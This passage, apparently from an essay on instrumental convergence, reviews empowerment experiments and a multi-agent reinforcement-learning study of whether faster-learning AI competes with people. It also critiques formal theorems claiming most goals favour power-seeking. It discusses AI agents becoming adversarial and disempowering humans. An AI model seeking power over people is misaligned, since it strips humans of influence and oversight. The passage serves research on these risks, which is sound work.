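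Some experiments measure a person's power directly. Turner and colleagues cite work on games in which agents that minimised a human player's empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of influence over the future, became adversarial, while agents that maximised it were helpful. But the player's empowerment was itself the agents' objective, so the results don't show that an agent with some other goal would reduce it as a means to an end. *Experiments in instrumental convergence* comes closer to testing that, using multi-agent reinforcement learning to test whether AI systems that learn faster than people will compete with them by default. Harris, one of the researchers, considers the set-up a useful model of the long-run limit, but not of the transition towards it.

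A theorem about disempowerment would need to represent what people can do and what they want, measure how much they lose, and account for how they react to the agent. The existing proofs keep the environment fixed while the goal changes. That works if people behave the same way whatever the agent's goal, because their behaviour can then be part of the transition function. But people would help an agent that was trying to cure a disease and fight one that was trying to take their farmland. Swapping the values of those two outcomes therefore also changes whether people help or oppose the agent. The agent no longer has the same options under the new goal, so the pairing of goals used to show that most favour seeking power can fail.
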